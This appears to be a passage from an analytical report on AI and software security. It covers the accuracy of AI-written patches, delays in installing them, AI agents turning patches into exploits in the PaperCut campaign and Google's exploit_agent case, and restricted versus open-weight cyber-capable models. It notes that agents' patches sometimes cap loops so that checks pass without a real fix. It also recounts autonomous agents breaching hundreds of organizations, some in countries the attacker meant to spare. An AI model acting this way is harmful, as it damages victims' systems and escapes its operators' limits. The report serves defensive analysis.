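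The final scores are a poor measure of which system wrote the best patches. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for Trail of Bits and 211 for Theori. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large program filled their disks.

### How often the patches are correct

A patch can stop the known crash and still be wrong. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents an input that triggered each planted flaw and had experts read the resulting patches. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, and the experts rejected 20 of them (38 percent). They rejected 26 of 57 (46 percent) from MultiRetrieval, a small research agent. Where a flaw caused an endless loop, for example, the agents often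 capped the number of repetitions without correcting the loop. One patch to an image program stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. The two top-scoring contest systems did better, with 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong.

Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 213 flaws from 32 real projects. They had found that about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older test closely matched repairs developers had already published, which suggests the models were partly remembering the answers. They therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code. They also generated many more inputs, some to trigger the flaw in other ways and some to check that ordinary use still gave the right output.

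The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97 percent of tasks but passed all the checks in only 59 percent. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved, and raising the spending limit fivefold made little difference. The tasks were harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed.

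In two smaller evaluations, *CodeMechanic* (2026) and *PatchIsland* (2026), people also inspected patches that had passed automatic tests. Each paper is named after the patching system it describes.

| Source | Agent and flaws | Patches that passed the basic checks | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code, contest flaws | 53 | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiRetrieval, contest flaws | 57 | 54% |
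| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 61% |
| *CodeMechanic* | CodeMechanic | 51 | 67% |
| *PatchIsland* | PatchIsland, intended flaws | 28 | 96% |
| *PatchIsland* | PatchIsland, unintended flaws | 14 | 29% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Shen and colleagues' basic check tested only whether the crash stopped, and CodeMechanic's 67 percent includes patches that block the crash but may still mishandle bad input. The difference between the two PatchIsland rows is more informative, although the numbers are small. It probably arose because the unintended flaws came without tests of whether the program still worked properly, so the system could not detect when a patch had broken something. Flaws that AI finds in old, poorly tested code will often lack such tests too.

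AI models patch a flaw much more reliably when they have good information about it. The security company 1Password had two models write 6,080 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 26 percent were clean fixes, 20 percent fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, and most of the rest left at least one way to exploit it. The success rate rose to 65 percent with good guidance and fell to 15 percent with wrong guidance. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* gives the average cost of an attempt as $2.11 for one model and $2.81 for the other. A clean fix therefore costs roughly $10, plus the time an engineer needs to identify it among about four patches.

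Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. One good reason to expect this is that exploits are easier to test than patches. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, and one success is enough. A patch has to block every input that reaches the flaw without changing the program's other behavior, and a limited set of tests cannot confirm that it does both.

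### Whether maintainers accept them

Google DeepMind built a patching agent called CodeMender. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* quotes CodeMender's developers as saying they got 72 fixes into open-source projects in six months. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the time that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The 72 fixes show that maintainers will accept such patches, but calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number they rejected.

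Since July 2026, Google has attached CodeMender's patches to the reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that many maintainers have received large numbers of AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google sends no patches to projects that refuse AI-written code. Its engineers still check each patch themselves, which Kilian and Ingram call a temporary measure. OpenAI has a similar program, Patch the Planet, in which security engineers work directly with maintainers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'*.

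The contest teams then competed for a further $1.4 million in prizes by searching real software for vulnerabilities. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Repairs still lag far behind reports. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent.

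Chrome has done much better. At Google, one agent proposes several fixes for each flaw, a second chooses among them, and others write tests. A developer then reviews the result. Models now draft fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Google's developers know the code, have good tests for it and can reject a bad patch without arguing with an outsider. A volunteer who receives a patch from a stranger's AI has to do much of the same checking with less help.

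### Why neither criterion identifies it as defensive

Automatic patch writing looks like the clearest defensive capability in this report. Lynn-Jones's comparison for tanks supports this, because without automatic patch writing defenders would repair fewer flaws and attackers would lose almost nothing.

Patches help defenders, but the firepower criterion does not classify them as defensive, because they add no destructive power. They do count under a looser reading, in which firepower is whatever raises an attacker's expected loss per attempt. But that reading covers nearly everything that helps a defender, so calling a patch defensive on that basis only restates that it helps defenders.

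The mobility criterion is more misleading because it associates speed with attack. A patch is valuable only if it arrives before the attacker does, so better patch writing helps mainly by making defenders faster. Strictly applied, the criterion does not cover patch writing, which does not shorten the attacker's time to a decisive result. But if any gain in speed is taken to favor attack, the criterion wrongly classifies patch writing as offensive.

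Railways posed the same problem for the mobility criterion, because they mostly helped the side that controlled the track. Software makers have a similar advantage, since they control the code and usually the channel that delivers updates. In both cases, which side can use the speed matters more than how great it is.

The systems that write patches are less clearly defensive than the patches themselves. To score well in DARPA's contest, a system also had to produce inputs that triggered flaws, which is the first step toward an exploit. DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems' code. A published patch can also show an attacker where the flaw was.

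CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that defenders could gain more than attackers from AI that hardens software if the AI does this reliably and defenders keep up with new discoveries. These conditions seem right, but the second depends largely on how quickly organizations install patches, which the model's properties don't determine.

### From a written patch to an installed one

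After a patch is written, somebody must test, release and install it, and AI has so far sped up the writing much more than the installing. Google says that assessing and fixing a flaw in Chrome, then testing and releasing the fix, can take one or two days. Chrome then downloads the update automatically, but the update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser, which many people put off. In July 2026, Google was testing two security releases a week and developing a way to update most of the browser while it runs. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is waiting and no window is open.

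Few organizations can do this, because most of them run software that other people wrote. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites estimates by the security firm Tuskira that companies commonly take two to six weeks to test a patch for an ordinary software package, and longer for embedded or regulated equipment. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from the private report of a flaw to an installed fix. The firm worked this out from the steps involved, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a survey of machines would be.

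Faster patch writing therefore helps some users much more than others. Software vendors took 52 days on average to fix vulnerabilities in 2021, according to a Google Project Zero figure that Shen and colleagues cite. Suppose AI cut this to one day. A company that needs four weeks to test and install the patch would be protected after 29 days instead of 80. A plant that updates its equipment only during a yearly shutdown would wait six months on average for the next one, so its time to protection would fall from about 235 days to 184, or only about a fifth.

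Operators of critical infrastructure often run customized machines on which they struggle to test patches, if they can patch them at all, Cybersecurity Dive reports. DARPA has tried to introduce these operators to the contest teams, with limited success. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organizations. Some operators thought their human staff were sufficient, and others wanted the help but could not get permission. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that much of the conversation with these operators is about the systems' ability to check patches. AI may help them most with this checking, since it could shorten the testing of patches as well as the writing, but it cannot help with a device that nobody can update.

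Installation is not always the main delay, however. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that the security company Mandiant now puts the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation at minus seven days, which means that attackers on average use a vulnerability a week before its patch is released. The average covers only exploited vulnerabilities, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could lower it considerably. Still, when attackers exploit a vulnerability before its patch exists, no customer can install the patch in time, and writing it sooner would have helped everyone.

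### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches faster also has drawbacks. In mid-November 2026, a string of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. Many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. An Associated Press story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of an attack or of any link between the outages.

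In October, AI helped uncover serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up afterward and that this had happened at the NSA, where an internal classified network went down on November 17. He blamed the installation of patches and did not attribute the failure to AI-written code.

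The other outages are weaker evidence. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer, but did not specify the fix's purpose. The Transportation Department blamed the FAA's outage on a router that flooded the air traffic control network, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The router was installed while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fiber. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to think the disruptions were unintended results of efforts to make systems safer. He may be right about more outages than the NSA's, but the published causes do not establish that.

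The growing number of patches makes such accidents more likely. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities in November 2026, up from 63 a year earlier, Observer reports. If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one failure would be 6 percent with 63 fixes and 71 percent with 1,235. No organization uses every affected product, so the increase for any one organization is smaller.

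Testing a patch reduces the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open for longer. Suppose two weeks of testing cuts the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and that an outage costs $1 million. Testing then saves $18,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million and attackers have a 0.02 percent chance of using the flaw on any given day, two weeks of delay costs about $14,000, so testing is worthwhile. If attackers become five times as likely to use the flaw, the delay costs $70,000, and the organization is better off installing the patch untested, even though an outage is then ten times as likely. Faster attackers can therefore make defenders' systems less reliable even when they never break in.

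## AI that turns patches into attacks

Attackers have become faster partly because they can learn about a flaw from the patch that removes it. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them, and the differences usually show where the flaw was. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* compares this to a game of spot the difference.

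Comparing the code before and after a patch greatly narrows the search for the vulnerability. If a patch changes 50 lines of a two-million-line program, an attacker can start with those 50 lines instead of considering the whole program, as they would when looking for a new vulnerability. Google gives much the same reason for thinking that AI helps attackers more with n-days than with zero-days.

Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take skill and patience, so most attackers left it to others. CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, says that most of the exploitation his company saw in the past came after somebody published a working exploit, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. Attackers can now use AI to develop an exploit from the patch instead of waiting for someone to publish one.

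A software maker can't easily give customers a patch while keeping it from attackers, who can download it too. Releasing the patch makes every machine that doesn't have it yet easier to attack. The main exception is software that runs only on the maker's own servers, which the maker can fix without sending anyone a copy.

### The PaperCut campaign

Schools, companies and other organizations use the program PaperCut to manage printing and charge for it. On August 27, 2026, its maker published an advisory about two vulnerabilities that together let an outsider run commands on a print server. Some attackers were already using them, and the company issued emergency patches, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). Security researchers used AI to build their own working exploits within a day of the disclosure.

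The security company GreyNoise reconstructed a much larger campaign that began four days after the advisory. Its timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time, includes these events:

- **August 31, 14:44.** The attacker creates an empty workspace and downloads the advisory, along with versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch.
- **15:54.** The attacker's system compares the versions, develops exploits and tests them on patched and unpatched servers.
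- **16:04.** The system asks the attacker for permission to continue.
- **16:09.** A newly built tool identifies 462 servers that may be vulnerable.
- **18:39.** The attacker breaks into a real target for the first time, in Australia.
- **21:00.** The attacker has full administrative control of that target's network.
- **September 1, 08:30.** AI agents launch the main campaign. They break into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.
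- **September 2, 15:45.** The last recorded break-in takes place.

The attacker first broke into a server three hours and 55 minutes after starting with an empty workspace, and eventually reached at least 440 servers. GreyNoise traced these to 395 organizations in 48 countries, plus some victims it could not name. It describes the attacker as probably Russian-speaking but does not specify whether the attacker was one person or a group. Hundreds of agents carried out the attack using OpenAI's Codex software, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in place of OpenAI's own. DeepSeek has published the parameters of many of its models, but GreyNoise does not identify which model the attacker used or establish that the attacker ran a private copy.

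Another security company, Blackpoint Cyber, recovered files that support the account of how the work began. According to its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the operator first collected advisories and release information and sorted patched versions from unpatched ones. AI then helped manage the campaign as well as write the code.

Four days passed between the advisory and the first break-in, but the attacker seems to have worked on PaperCut for only the last four hours. If it had started when the advisory came out, it could probably have broken into servers that same day. Owners who took three days to install the patch were safe from this attacker mainly because it started late.

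The break-ins were fast, but most did not go deep. The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. One was an American high school, where this took seven minutes. The attacker left many of the other networks alone after the first break-in, so the low number doesn't show that they resisted. At least one target did hold out, behind a web firewall run by the company Cloudflare.

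The agents also attacked countries that the attacker wanted to avoid. The attacker had listed 28, but GreyNoise's table of victims has 20 servers in eight of them, including China, Brazil and South Africa. (Help Net Security adds Russia, which is not in the table.) A criminal can probably tolerate such mistakes, but a government that used agents in the same way might attack a country it had meant to leave out of a conflict.

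It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI, since nobody ran the same campaign without it. Skilled groups could already move quickly. Moses and his colleagues at Amazon saw groups linked to China try to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. AI may contribute more by letting less skilled attackers work at a similar pace, and against hundreds of targets at once.

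### The PHP flaws

Information about a fix got out early in the case of the two PHP vulnerabilities whose patches caused trouble at the NSA in the autumn of 2026. PHP runs on roughly 70 percent of websites whose programming language is known, and the flaws affected every version from the previous decade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The security companies Calif and Wiz reported them in August, and OpenAI independently found the same underlying problem. The PHP Foundation planned to publish the patches and the details together on October 21.

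The flaws stayed secret until October 20, when their identifying numbers began to circulate, along with some false information. A video of a limited demonstration then went online by mistake. At 07:41 on October 21, more than six hours before the planned release, the company Chainguard published software that contained the fix. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* takes this sequence from the PHP Foundation's account.

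Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and its analysts later found in the records that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the disclosure and three days before the first known leak. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, but there was no public patch to work from. Several more attempts began at about 02:00 on October 21, over five hours before Chainguard's release, so the early copy of the fix does not explain those either. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves, as three groups of researchers had already done, or they may have learned of them from a leak that nobody has traced.

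A far larger wave of exploitation attempts followed the release of the patches. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Even on the most cautious reading of those figures, the hourly rate rose more than tenfold. The increase can't be attributed to the patches alone, because the technical details and the first public exploits came out at about the same time. Some of the traffic may also have come from researchers.

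Most of these attempts seem to have failed. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in but withdrew the report on October 22, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* said that most public exploits did not work reliably on real systems and that many were AI-written. But VulnCheck built one that worked against several recent versions, so the flaws could be exploited with enough care.

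Even exploits that failed made work for defenders. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of them appeared online after the patches, and that security staff had to check each one. Comparing two versions of a program shows where the flaw was, but building an exploit that works on other people's machines is a separate task, and it was hard for PHP.

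### Google's finding of November 2026

In PaperCut's case, the attacker's system stopped at least once for permission. As of September, Google had seen no attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In mid-November, Google announced that it had found a fully autonomous system, designed to run without stopping for permission, on a server that someone had left open to the internet.

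Google calls the system exploit_agent. It connects several AI models, some running on the operator's own computers, and continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after patch announcements. When it finds a likely flaw, it writes an exploit and launches it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that comments in the code were in Russian and that most targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

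The evidence is a little weaker than that headline. The server also held data stolen from victims, which makes it very unlikely that the project was only an experiment. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not tie the stolen data to any exploit the system had written, or say how many organizations the system had affected. A comment in one of the files called the system a pilot. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further, calling it the first example Google had identified of attackers automating the whole process, including the break-in. She has seen more of the evidence than Google has published, so she may well be right.

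Google also found that such tools "trade stealth for velocity." They produce a lot of traffic and leave recognizable traces in their code. The models also sometimes invent details, including targets that do not exist.

### How the time to exploitation has changed

The most widely quoted measure comes from Mandiant, Google's security company, which now puts the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploit a flaw on average a week before its patch is released. Zafran, another security company, reports that the figure took seven years to fall from 63 days to below zero.

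A mean of this kind can fall even if attackers get no faster at using patches. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, starting on nine of them ten days after the patch and on the other 50 days before it. The mean is plus four days. The next year, with the same timings, they exploit seven flaws after the patch and three before it, and the mean is minus eight days. Attackers who worked from patches took ten days in both years, and the mean fell only because the share of zero-days rose.

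A mean below zero is therefore weak evidence about how fast attackers work once they have a patch. A better measure would exclude zero-days and give the median time for the rest. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* comes closer to measuring how fast attackers work after disclosure. It reports that the time between disclosure and exploitation fell from weeks to days during the second half of 2025, but it summarizes what Google's security staff observed and mainly covers attacks on cloud services.

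Google has also counted exploited vulnerabilities, in Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The main results appear in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026):

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
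| Remainder per month, mostly n-days | 2.6 | 6.6 |

The last row is approximate because it comes from subtracting Google's rounded averages. It suggests that attackers exploited about two and a half times as many n-days per month in 2026 as in 2025, while their use of zero-days rose by a little more than a third. We would expect this pattern if AI helped attackers most with patches, but Google says only that this explanation is possible. Disclosures per month also doubled between January and August 2026, which gave attackers more n-days to choose from, and the count does not measure how quickly they used them.

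Individual cases of fast exploitation are unrepresentative. An AI agent working for defenders found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and in 2026 attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups exploited it within a week. But Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and the fast cases are the ones that security companies write about.

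### The gap between two response times

AI that works from patches fits the mobility criterion better than any other cyber capability considered so far, because it clearly shortens the time an attacker needs to break in. It does little to make attacking harder or riskier. The nearest thing to firepower here is the noise these tools make, which should increase an attacker's risk of getting caught. But GreyNoise had been watching the PaperCut attacker's internet address since early July, and the attacker was still using it at the end of August.

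The mobility criterion applies here for the same reason it applied to armies that could strike before the other side had mobilized. When a patch is released, an attacker can start building an exploit while the machine's owner still has to install the patch. If the attacker finishes first, the machine is exposed until the owner installs it.

Suppose an attacker without AI needs 20 days to turn a patch into an exploit, and an attacker with AI needs one:

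| How the owner installs patches | Days to install | Days exposed without AI | Days exposed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After two weeks of testing | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| After four weeks of testing | 28 | 8 | 27 |
| At a shutdown six months away | 180 | 160 | 179 |

The owner who tests for two weeks goes from no exposure to 13 days of exposure, and the two slower owners are each exposed for 19 more days than before. The extra days make little difference to the owner who waits six months, because the machine was already exposed for most of that time. Owners who can never install a patch gain nothing from its release. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks in October were older models that no longer received patches.

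Defenders can use AI too, for example to test patches faster. If that cuts the time to install a patch from four weeks to two, the owner is still exposed for 13 days, compared with eight before either side had AI. To get back to eight, the owner would have to install the patch within nine days, saving the same 19 days that the attacker saved. For organizations that take weeks to install a patch, the net effect probably favors attackers.

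Automatic updates reverse this result. If a patch reaches every machine in half a day and the exploit takes a full day to build, no vulnerable machines are left when the exploit is ready. AI that writes patches then helps defenders a great deal, because each patch takes effect before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

The margin may be thin, however. In May, India's cybersecurity agency asked organizations to fix flaws that attackers were already using against internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. An attacker who started at once and worked as fast as the one in the PaperCut case would still have eight hours left before that deadline. Software makers also often send an automatic update to a small share of users first, in case it breaks something, and an attacker needs only one of those early copies to begin.

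The mobility criterion therefore gives the right answer for a company that takes a month to install a patch and the wrong one for a browser that updates itself overnight, even though the AI and the patch may be the same. It was right about PaperCut because hundreds of owners had not installed the patch five days after the advisory. But it describes the PaperCut break-ins better than the campaign as a whole, since the attacker had taken full control of only 12 networks when GreyNoise last checked.

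### A defensive act that informs attackers

A patch is about as clearly defensive as anything in software. Like Jervis's fort, it cannot be used to attack anyone, and nobody who sees a company release one will think the company is preparing an attack. Patches should therefore be reassuring by the standard of distinguishability, which for Jervis concerned what others infer about a state's intentions. But a patch also contains technical information that is useful to attackers, whatever its maker intends.

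Patching also differs from the security dilemma in whom it endangers. In the security dilemma, a state that protects itself makes its rivals less safe, whereas a software maker that releases a patch to protect customers who install it quickly makes its own slower customers less safe. Withholding the patch would help little when attackers already know about the flaw, as some did with PaperCut. Releasing it without explaining what it fixes would give customers less reason to install it quickly, and an AI system that compares every new version with the last would still notice the change.

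Comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program looks the same whether the purpose is attack or defense. A defender may do it to judge how urgent a patch is, to test the patch, or to recognize attacks on unpatched machines. Researchers who built PaperCut exploits within a day of the disclosure did much the same work as the attacker who followed them. An observer who saw someone download both versions and give them to a model could not tell whether that person was an attacker or a defender until the exploit reached someone else's server.

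Outsiders can tell from a patch when attacks are likely. Before the PHP patches came out, French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install them. They had no evidence of an attack on their own systems, but they knew that a fix was coming and that attackers would be able to read it at the same time they did.

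## Copied models and restricted models

A software maker has to send a patch to every customer, so attackers can get it too. An AI developer has more choice about who gets a model. It can keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and decide who may use them, or publish them and permanently give up that control. In April 2026, Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private and let only chosen defenders use the model. About four months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds some kinds of exploit nearly as well as Mythos Preview.

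### Who had access, and when

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners use the model for defensive work. They pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover these charges.

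On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The first open-weight model of this kind came out less than three months later.

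### How far behind open-weight models are

Z.ai had published an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on June 16. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack in stages. One network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models (those with private weights) had done four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models.

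The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep agreed in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

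GLM-5.3 came out the next month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). On a benchmark of flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. In a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of tasks and Mythos in 6 percent.

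Two other popular open-weight models scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, so GLM-5.3 was the only one of the three that had caught up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free rival look dangerous, but CAISI, which has no such interest, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities.

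Two research groups have made broader estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of cyber capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. In April, the safety research firm Lyptus Research had estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

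| Who measured | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Fasano and colleagues, Chrome exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | about 4 |
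| Barry, index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 |

The two results for GLM-5.3 are not quite consistent. Six to seven months before August was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at exploiting Chrome but not at everything else.

Most of these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but developers have their models before then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic. If so, Anthropic had the capability about six months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Its first partners had it for about four of those months, and the organizations that joined in June had it for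 less than three.

### Why copying is not mobility

A tank belongs to one army and can be in only one place. If a defender spreads 1,000 tanks evenly over ten sectors and an attacker sends 500 against one of them, the attacker has five times as many tanks there until the defender's reinforcements arrive. Speed matters here because tanks are scarce and moving one to a sector takes it away from another, so the faster army can have more tanks where the fighting is.

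Published weights are not scarce in this way. An attacker who runs a copy of GLM-5.3 does not take it away from a defender, and either can run a thousand copies if they pay for the computing power. Nobody has to withdraw a copy from one network to protect another. The argument for the mobility criterion depends on moving scarce forces, so it barely applies to a model both sides can run wherever they like.

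Model weights travel quickly, but this is the spread of a technology, whereas the mobility criterion concerns the movement of forces. When more armies bought machine guns before 1914, the weapon spread, but regiments did not march any faster. If the criterion covered spread, it would classify every model with public weights as offensive, even one that could only write patches.

The spread of a capability ends the disparity in power that exists while only one side has it. Armies often needed years to equip themselves with a rival's new weapon, but anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model on the day it is released.

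When both sides have the same model, it can favor one only if they use it differently. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so $46,000 would buy an attacker or a defender about 1,000 such attempts. An attacker could spend them all on one program, while a company with the same budget and 100 programs to protect could afford only ten on each. The attacker gains from choosing where to strike because the defender has to divide its budget, and this gain would be just as large if the model were slow.

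Software defenders can share work in a way that armies spread along a frontier cannot. If 1,000 companies use the same program, its maintainer can search it once for vulnerabilities and send them all the patch. The attacker's advantage from concentrating effort is therefore smallest for widely used programs with a well-funded maintainer, and largest for software that only one company runs.

Attackers and defenders have both already used open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.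 The critic seems right about hospitals, but this difference is between the users and would remain whichever model they ran.

### Limits to copying

The argument so far is too simple because a copied model is more useful to some users than to others. Users still need computing power and skill, some have code that others cannot see, and some get the newest models first.

Running GLM-5.3 privately at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. Few criminals own that much hardware, but they can rent it or use a smaller model. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attack on Firefox that used the full model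 and needed about $1,000 of computing. At these prices, the cost of computing limits how many programs an attacker can search, but a small group can still afford to search one. The cost probably matters more to volunteer maintainers, who have many bugs to check and no income from finding them.

Dennison said that the results of Semgrep's tests depended more on the software around a model, which selects the relevant code and directs the model to it, than on the choice of model. This gives experienced teams an advantage, but other people can copy that software as easily as they can copy the model's weights. Anthropic gives the search tools it built for its partners only to trusted security teams that ask for them, which delays copying, but all seven finalists in DARPA's contest published their tools.

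A bank can let a model read the private source code and design documents of its internal systems, while an outsider with the same model has to work without them. This advantage may last longest, because a better model does not give attackers files they have never obtained. It doesn't help with open-source programs, which anyone can read. It helps only partly with programs that a company ships to customers, since attackers can study those copies, as the PaperCut attacker did.

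Anthropic's restricted release deliberately gave defenders early access, and the value of that head start depends on how fast they repair the flaws they find. Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws in a program on the first day, and its maintainers repair ten a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, 60 flaws remain, and after seven months 30 remain. Maintainers who repair 25 a month have fixed everything after four months, so a longer head start would gain them nothing.

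The actual repair rate was nearer the slow end for many open-source projects. More than two months after GLM-5.3 came out, they had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, as far as the company knew. Mozilla made much better use of its early access.

The program was also small. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and about 200 organizations had joined by June. That number understates how many people benefited, because many partners write software that others depend on. Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a factory that runs its own old software benefits little when partners search their own software for flaws.

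### Why large investors get capabilities first

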